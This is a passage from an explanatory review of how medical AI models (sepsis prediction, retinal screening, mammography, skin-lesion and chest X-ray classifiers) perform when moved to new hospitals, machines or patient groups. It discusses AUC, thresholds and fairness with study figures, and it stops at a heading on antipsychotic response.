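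Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 in live use across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had tuned it locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
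|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 kept running in the background, and its AUC on the same encounters ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 had a higher AUC at every site, and its AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

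The AUC was lower at the two specialist referral centres, in Michigan and Oregon, than at the systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. The referral centres had more sepsis, and more of it began after the patient had left the emergency department. Lyons and colleagues found the same pattern with version 1.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Even at the site with the highest PPV, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. In an analysis that scored each prediction separately, staff would have had to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

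The alert threshold each hospital needed varied widely even after local tuning, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alarms.

Two features of the study may have made version 2 look more accurate than it is. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The live alerts may also have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a patient could meet the definition partly because of an alert. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch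 to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### The same model with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.75

Dutta and colleagues show how much an AUC can depend on which patients are in the test. They studied version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The system had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. The test covered 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. The model ran silently, so its scores could not affect treatment.

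Using the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The margin over chance was 36% smaller in the second group, although the model, hospitals, months and definition were the same.

Most people who visit an emergency department go home the same day. They made up 68% of the encounters, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis, compared with 10% of those admitted from the emergency department. The AUC rests on random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and the study's counts show what kinds of pairs these were:

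- In 52% of pairs, the patient with sepsis had been admitted from the emergency department and the other patient had gone home from it.
- In 15% of pairs, both patients had been admitted from the emergency department.
- The remaining 33% were other combinations, such as a direct admission compared with a surgical patient.

Only 15% of the pairs compared two admitted emergency patients, and the model ranked 75% of those correctly. For the overall AUC to reach 0.89, it must have ranked about 91% of the other pairs correctly. Many of those other pairs were easy to rank because they compared someone ill enough to be admitted with someone well enough to leave.

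The AUC was also lower where care was more intensive. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to a narrower case mix, since nearly everyone in intensive care is at high risk.

The model was also scored on two other definitions of sepsis: SEP-1, which is used in a national measure of hospital quality, and Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses for surveillance.

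| Definition of sepsis | AUC, all encounters | AUC, admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The model's margin shrinks by 57% between the most favourable combination (0.94) and the least favourable (0.69). This drop is about as large as the apparent loss at Michigan in 2021, but it occurs without moving the model to a new hospital.

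Comparing Michigan's AUC of 0.63 with version 2's 0.82 there in 2026 is misleading. The 0.63 came from admitted patients and a sepsis definition that included the CDC's criteria, both of which were associated with lower performance at Mass General Brigham, whereas the later study also counted emergency visits and used Sepsis-3. The fair comparison is between the two versions on the same encounters in the later study, where version 1 did worse at every site. Its AUC at one site was only 0.65, even with the easier mix of patients.

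The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole hospital stays or single predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently in 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Boston area, without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. They then checked at every hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and averaged the results. This gave an AUC of 0.62, which reduced the margin over chance (0.5) by two thirds.

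The number of false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24 under the hourly method. This method is closer to what a clinician responding to repeated alerts would experience, but it also has arbitrary elements, such as the eight-hour limit. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they scored single predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

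Not every sepsis model has done badly at a new site. Duke University has used its own model, Sepsis Watch, in North Carolina since November 2018. Duke developed the model, a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of measurements over time, on patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the preprint of a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on stored records from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio.

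The test covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, although the data came from a different state than the development data and were collected at least four years later, during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model did about equally well for Black and White patients.

The preprint does not make clear whether these scores were higher or lower than Duke's. It gives the original AUC as 0.882 in one place and 0.83 in another, and reports 0.943 for a later group of Duke patients. Most of the Ohio sites would show a loss only against the 0.943, and it would be small.

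The test population was also favourable. It included only people who came to emergency departments, most of whom did not have sepsis, and only the first 36 hours of each encounter. Epic's version 2 had an AUC of about 0.90 in the emergency departments at Mass General Brigham. Clinicians' decisions may also have improved Sepsis Watch's results, because the model uses medications as an input and Valan and colleagues counted predictions up to the moment a patient met the sepsis criteria. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 16% and 24% of its alerts were correct, about the same as for version 2. The Ohio results are good evidence that a sepsis model can keep its ranking ability in a new health system, but they do not show how early it would warn clinicians of cases they had not yet noticed.

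### How much of the gap was distribution shift

Outside evaluations of Epic's models have usually produced lower scores than the company's own. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies from 34 sites, covering 2.3 million patients. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the pooled AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65. Epic's other pooled AUCs were 0.79 for predicting deterioration, 0.76 for death, 0.70 for readmission and 0.62 for missed appointments. The pooled AUC for every tool was lower than Epic's figure.

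An AUC of 0.65 would mean that the sepsis model had lost between 42% and 55% of the margin over chance that Epic reported. But the review combined studies with very different designs and patients, so its average also reflects differences in how sepsis was defined and in case mix. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The review's search ended in August 2025, before the 2026 studies of version 2.

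Part of version 1's poor performance came from the way Epic built it. A model that responds to antibiotic orders gives little new information at any hospital, including the ones that supplied its training data. At Michigan, version 1 ranked patients hardly better than a simple model based mainly on vital signs and nursing scores. These weaknesses would have existed without any distribution shift, although they did not show in the AUCs that Epic reported.

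The definition and timing of sepsis probably account for much of the drop in AUC from Epic's 0.76–0.83 to 0.63. The best evidence is that the drop largely disappeared with version 2, when Epic and the outside researchers both used Sepsis-3 and scored the model similarly. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four health systems found 0.82 to 0.92. The untuned model also reached 0.86 in the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, so local tuning may not explain the close match at the four systems.

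Distribution shift is the most likely explanation for the differences between hospitals. Version 1 scored from 0.65 to 0.84 at the four systems in 2026, even though the researchers used the same definition and method at each. Differences in case mix may explain much of this variation, since both versions did worse where patients were sicker, and Dutta and colleagues found a similar drop between groups of patients within a single health system. The rest could reflect real differences in how well the inputs predict sepsis, for example because hospitals order tests at different times. The simulation method that Gulati and colleagues used for heart-disease models could separate these two causes, but it requires predicted probabilities. A hospital would first have to use its own patients' outcomes to convert Epic's scores, which range from 0 to 100, into probabilities.

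## Eye and breast screening when the clinic or the machine changes

Epic's sepsis models did worse at hospitals with sicker patients. Models can also have problems when the patients stay much the same but the room, camera or software changes. When Thai clinics used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease on real patients, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took. In a retrospective test in Scotland, which didn't affect anyone's care, a breast-screening model flagged about three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machines.

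### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of its diabetic patients each year. It had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

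In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) spent eight months interviewing nurses and watching them screen patients as 11 clinics began using Google's eye-screening system. Nurses had previously emailed photographs to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks, and waited another week or two for the results. Google's system could give a result in under ten minutes, and its accuracy in earlier tests was above 90%.

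The system checked each photograph's quality before looking for disease. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any photograph below a certain standard, because a blur or a dark patch might hide signs of disease. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and many of their pictures fell below the standard.

Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which for some meant losing a day's work or finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could take so much time and money. The system ran on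 remote servers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, and only patients who needed a referral got one (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients some unnecessary journeys but gave the specialists back part of the work that the system was meant to take off them.

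Nurses also saw advantages in the system. Some hoped to learn from its readings, or to cite them when doctors dismissed the nurses' own. When the system did give a result, nurses could immediately refer a patient with signs of disease.

### Refusals and wrong answers

If the system calls a diseased eye healthy, the patient goes home untreated and may lose sight. Rejecting the photograph may send the patient on a needless journey, but it gives no false reassurance. Poor lighting changes the inputs, and the quality rule turned much of the resulting risk of error into rejections. Sensitivity and specificity usually cover only the photographs that a system grades, so they can stay high while rejections increase.

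*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) validated a system on 25,326 gradable photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% for moderate or worse retinopathy. Because the test included no unreadable photographs, it could not measure how often the system would reject one.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the system prospectively on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. A retina specialist also checked every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the correct answers.

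| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Google's system | Specialists checking the images |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system missed fewer cases than the specialists and raised about as many false alarms. The trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a trial of the system's accuracy, almost certainly this one. The results therefore come from roughly the same period in which the system was rejecting many photographs, not from a later, repaired version.

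The sites referred 31.5% of patients for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable photographs or poor vision, so the share referred because of a refusal can be no higher than that. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that the expected benefits, such as more patients following up on referrals, remained unproven. They add that accurate detection will not help patients if the local health system has no specialist to treat them.

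The largest published check on the system in routine use comes from southern India, where it had screened about 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), specialists regraded a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites. The system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, was 97.0%, and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so it missed no patient with advanced retinopathy.

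The system rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), while the specialists found only 596 (13.1%) ungradable, so at least 351 of the rejected photographs were good enough for a specialist to read. By comparison, a specificity of 96.4% implies about 125 false alarms for advanced disease in the whole sample. Rejections were more than twice as common in patients over 60 (32.5%) as in younger ones (14.9%), possibly because older people more often have cataracts or pupils that do not widen fully.

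Brant and colleagues say that the quality standard was a deliberate choice to protect accuracy and that each institution could adjust it. A looser standard would reduce refusals but let through more of the photographs that are likely to produce errors. Their figures may slightly overstate accuracy because they left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree. The system's training data included images from Indian hospitals, so India was not an entirely new setting for it.

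The refusal rate in India was close to the rate in Thailand several years earlier, although nurses and technicians in India could take up to three pictures of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupils. Google has since licensed the model to partners in both countries, who aim to provide six million free screenings over a decade, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*.

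### Comparisons of several retinal systems

Google's results do not necessarily apply to other companies' products. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven retinal screening algorithms on photographs of United States veterans and found that sensitivity varied widely. The patients and cameras were the same for all seven, so the differences must have come from the algorithms, for example from their training data or thresholds. The comparison is good evidence that a hospital cannot assume one product will do as well as another. It is weaker evidence that algorithms lose accuracy at a new site, because showing that would also require each algorithm's score on data from its original source. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* cites the comparison as a reason to test commercial products in prospective trials.

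A larger comparison in England had more encouraging results. Researchers tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from the North East London screening programme, one of the most diverse in the National Health Service (NHS). *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease and similar performance across population groups. But only eight of the 25 companies invited agreed to take part, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). Companies that expected to do badly had a reason to decline, so the eight systems tested may be better than the market as a whole.

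### A mammography software update in Scotland

In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall women with suspicious images for further tests. The recall rate is the share of women recalled. In the United Kingdom, two people normally read each mammogram, and health services hope AI can replace one of them.

Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial system called Mia on the records of 55,916 women who attended screening in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Mia scores each woman's mammograms from 0 to 1, and its developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. The Scottish service used five machines, all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia had worked with an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on this one.

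At the developer's threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service actually recalled, because its scores were too high for that threshold. It still ranked the mammograms very well, with an AUC of 0.95, and flagged 97% of the cancers that screening had found.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens so that it could choose a better threshold for the site, and it chose 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, at a different date on each. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed, and there was no jump on the fifth machine, which did not receive the update.

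| Monthly recall rate | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The update included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked. The human readers coped with them, and the first reader's sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly. Because the machines were updated on different dates, this is unusually strong evidence about the cause, since a change in the women attending or in the season would not have followed each machine's update.

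### Why a fixed threshold fails, and what a new one repairs

A fixed threshold works as intended only while similar images keep getting similar scores. Suppose an update adds 0.15 to every score. A healthy woman's mammogram that used to score 0.20 now scores 0.35, which is above a threshold of 0.2938. The women's ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC, but the model recalls many more of them. Raising the threshold by 0.15 would completely reverse the effect. Real shifts are less uniform, so a new threshold reverses only part of it.

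Kheiron set separate thresholds for the two versions of the machine's software, 0.2712 before the update and 0.4319 after it. The researchers tested these thresholds on the 45,444 screens they had not given to the company.

| | Mia, original threshold | Mia, two new thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

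The new thresholds prevented about 16,000 recalls, but Mia no longer flagged 21 of the 298 cancers it had flagged before. It still flagged more cancers than the first reader, including 47 of 138 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screening visits after the readers had found nothing. But its recall rate remained more than twice the first reader's and above the national limit of 9%. That limit applies to two readers with a third to settle disagreements, and the developer recommends using Mia with a human reader.

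Choosing a threshold requires many confirmed cancers, and cancers are rare in screening. The first recalibration in Aberdeen used 200. The service found about eight per 1,000 women, so collecting that many would take some 25,000 screens, or about 16 months. After the update, there were so few cancers that the researchers had to supply another 35. A hospital that waited for this much evidence after every update would use the wrong threshold for a long time.

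Mia's developer had its own evidence that the product worked on different equipment. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) tested it on 275,900 mammograms from several manufacturers' machines and concluded that it generalised. But a test that includes several manufacturers may not cover every model and software version, and in Aberdeen the problem arose within a single manufacturer's range.

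### Other machines and other models

Google's breast-screening system had similar trouble with the same model of Hologic machine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested the system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). With thresholds tuned for each service, its recall rate was 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia.

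They then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds based on mammograms from about eight years earlier. The sites belonged to two screening services, where the system's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers noticed the gap within about two weeks, because recall rates are available long before anyone knows which women have cancer. They raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. This met their goal of staying within two percentage points of the human reader at the first service but not at the second, where the human rate was then 4.7%.

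The AUC was 0.98 in both the stored data and live use, so the system lost none of its margin over chance, even though it recalled two to three times as many women as the human reader. However, the live AUC is based on only 73 cancers. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap in recalls not only to the machines but also to the human readers, who had become more cautious about recalling women since 2016, and to a change in the mix of cases.

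A shift can also lower the scores, which is more dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) retrospectively ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
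| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

At the shared threshold, the system would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers radiologists had found on the Philips machines, but only four of the 82 they had found on the other two makes. Its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the low Philips scores. Setting a separate threshold for each machine cut the share of all women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught four of the 12 missed Philips cancers. Sensitivity on the Philips machines was still well below the radiologists' 94.3%, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for AI.

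That suggestion is based on only 35 Philips cancers, including two interval cancers, and the 95% interval for the 77.1% is 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them, which tends to make the repair look better than it would be on new patients.

Updating the AI can also change its scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a clinic that bases its workflow on the score would still need to check how many healthy women now receive a 10.

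### Breast screening with AI in routine use

Despite these problems, AI has done well in large screening programmes where radiologists still decide whom to recall. The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Among the first 80,033 women, 2.2% were recalled with AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of each group had a false positive, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

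Later analyses covered more women and longer follow-up. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In the most recent results, sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, at the same specificity of 98.5%, and there were 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse on this measure.

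*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screning* (2025) describes a test of AI across Germany's national programme. With AI support, cancer detection was 18% higher, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20% higher. The study did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gain.

These results show that AI can help in live use, but they compare radiologists with and without AI support and do not measure how the AI's scores change from one machine to another. The Swedish trial also used the scores in a way that limited the harm a shift could do. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. If an update had pushed the scores up, more mammograms would have gone to a second radiologist, but the AI could not have recalled thousands of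 healthy women by itself. If the scores had dropped, some women with cancer would have had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two.

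## Skin-lesion and schizophrenia models on new patient groups

The mammography models lost accuracy when the machines changed. A model can also be used on patients unlike those in its training data, such as those with darker skin, rarer diseases or a different stage of an illness. Two well-known studies measured the effect of such differences, one on skin-cancer detectors and the other on models that predict whether patients with schizophrenia will recover on medication. Both were retrospective, so neither affected anyone's care.

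### Three skin-cancer models on Stanford photographs

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, taken between 2010 and 2020. Biopsies showed that 171 of the lesions were malignant and the other 485 benign. No earlier public collection had included biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin.

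The researchers grouped the photographs by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). There were 208 photographs of light skin (types I–II), 241 of types III–IV and 207 of dark skin (types V–VI). For each lesion on dark skin, they looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. The light-skin group contained 49 cancers and the dark-skin group contained 48.

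They then tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm is available online. DeepDerm is the researchers' reconstruction of a well-known 2017 model, and HAM 10000 is named after the public image collection they trained it on.

| Model | AUC on its original test | AUC on DDI | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | about 65% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 84% |
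| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 60% |

Daneshjou and colleagues describe these drops as 27% to 36% of the original AUC. The drops are much larger as a share of the margin over chance.

### Skin tone and rare diagnoses

All three models had a lower AUC on dark skin than on light skin. Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. The researchers repeated the comparison without uncommon diagnoses, which they mostly defined as diseases that affect fewer than one person in 10,000.

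| | Light skin, all diagnoses | Dark skin, all diagnoses | Light skin, common only | Dark skin, common only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 49 | 48 | 42 | 16 |
| AUC, ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AUC, DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| AUC, HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUC, dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Skin tone cannot be the main reason for the overall drop, because the models lost between 48% and 71% of their margin even on the light-skin photographs.

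The comparison by skin tone is uncertain. When the researchers could not find a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis, they used one with a similar diagnosis. Two thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon types, compared with one in seven on light skin. A model that was less accurate only on uncommon cancers would therefore appear less accurate on dark skin.

ModelDerm's gap disappeared when the researchers counted only common diagnoses. Its training data included Asian as well as white patients, which may have helped. The other two models still did worse on dark skin, but with only 16 common cancers in that group, chance could explain the difference. DeepDerm's 95% interval for that group runs from 0.42 to 0.67.

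The gap was clearer in the share of cancers the models caught at their original thresholds. ModelDerm caught 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm caught 69% and 23%. Both differences were statistically significant. Both models also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, so they probably gave lower scores to both cancerous and benign lesions there. A lower threshold for dark skin would catch more cancers, but it would not improve DeepDerm's ability to distinguish them from benign lesions, which was no better than chance on dark skin.

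HAM 10000 had the highest AUC of the three models, but it classified nearly every lesion as benign and detected only 6% of the cancers in the whole collection, compared with 68% on its original test. As with the mammography systems, its threshold transferred much worse than its ranking of lesions.

### Photography and harder cases

Even on light skin with common diagnoses, the models lost between 40% and 63% of their margin. One possible reason is the type of image. Stanford's staff took the pictures from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone, whereas HAM 10000 was trained only on dermoscopy images, which are taken with a magnifying lens and a light. DeepDerm was trained on both kinds, and ModelDerm mostly on ordinary photographs.

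No experiment isolated the effect of photography, but the ranking of the models suggests that it was not decisive. HAM 10000 had the best AUC even though its training data included no ordinary photographs. The researchers suggest that it benefited from more reliable labels, because biopsies had confirmed all the cancers in its training data. An earlier report on the project, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), notes that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites as DDI, which makes peculiarities of the Stanford clinics a less likely cause.

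The lesions were also unusually hard to judge. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole that is obviously harmless, so the benign lesions in DDI had looked suspicious. The dermatologists' AUC on the whole collection was 0.72, far below the models' scores on their original tests. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from harder cases.

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of a 2019 international contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on images chosen to be closer to clinical practice. Balanced accuracy is the share of cases a model classifies correctly in each category, averaged over the categories. Diagnoses missing from the training data, which have also caused trouble in other tests, were particularly difficult.

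### What training on diverse photographs recovered

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by continuing the models' training on 60% of the DDI photographs. They tested the models on a separate 20% and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, light skin | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DeepDerm, dark skin | 0.50 | 0.74 |
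| HAM 10000, light skin | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000, dark skin | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning closed the performance gap between skin tones, and both models then did better on dark skin than the dermatologists had. It recovered about 60% of the drop from the original AUC on dark skin. On light skin, it recovered 41% of the drop for DeepDerm and 10% for HAM 10000. The remaining drop may be because the photographs are hard to classify, but the models were fine-tuned on only a few hundred images, and a larger set might have recovered more.

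The researchers also tried three training methods designed to make a model work equally well across groups, using only DeepDerm's original data. None narrowed the gap, perhaps partly because the original images had no skin-type labels, so the methods had to treat each image source as a group.

### Newer skin models

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of skin tone and unfamiliar disease in four networks. One was a conventional network trained on skin-cancer images. The other three were foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Two of these, DermLIP and MONET, learned from skin images and text, and the third, DINOv3, learned from general photographs. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its outputs for each task.

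The test of unfamiliar disease used SCIN, a collection of 6,517 images that mostly show conditions other than cancer, such as eczema and infections. The cancer network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on eight categories of the kind it was trained on, but 0.21 on SCIN's seven categories, where guessing would score 0.14. It lost about 86% of its margin over chance. DermLIP's balanced accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.36, a loss of about 45% of its margin over chance. The categories changed along with the patients, so these are not ordinary external validations.

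On DDI, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the network. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone.

The evidence that unfamiliar diseases cause large losses is good, but the evidence that skin tone matters little is weaker. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the drop on unfamiliar diseases came from a seven-way task while the skin-tone gap came from a two-way one, so the two are not directly comparable. The simple classifiers had also trained on DDI photographs of every skin tone, which Daneshjou and colleagues had already found closes the skin-tone gap. A clinic that installed a finished model would not have that advantage.

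Other recent evidence is mixed. Kunwor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rikhye and colleagues in which a commercial system's errors depended more on the type of skin condition than on demographics. But *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies with a pooled AUC of about 0.88, found that accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin, and substantially lower in community clinics and on smartphone images.

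The Fitzpatrick scale, used to measure skin tone, adds more uncertainty. It describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned whether it is valid and repeatable enough for fairness tests.

### Whether a fair model stays fair at a new hospital

Fine-tuning closed the gap between skin tones on photographs from one health system. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays to test whether gaps between patient groups that are closed at one site stay closed at others. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, and tested them on five collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States.

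They measured fairness by comparing how often a model missed disease in different groups. For example, ordinary training produced a 20-point gap in missed cases of enlarged heart between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Models whose internal features revealed more about patients' age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they used these traits as shortcuts. Several training methods closed the gaps in Boston with little or no loss of AUC.

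The fairness corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Models with the best AUCs in Boston also tended to have the best AUCs elsewhere, but the fairest models did not always remain the fairest. Yang and colleagues checked 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic trait. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at the new sites ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

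In another test, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays was almost equally likely to call a sick man or a sick woman healthy. When the researchers ran it on the Boston X-rays, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Even without data from a new hospital, a developer can improve the chance that a model will be fair there. Across 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and trait, the models whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics were fairer at new sites, on average, than the models that had been fairest in Boston. But in the task of recognising healthy X-rays, models with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups.

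### Predicting who will recover on antipsychotic drugs

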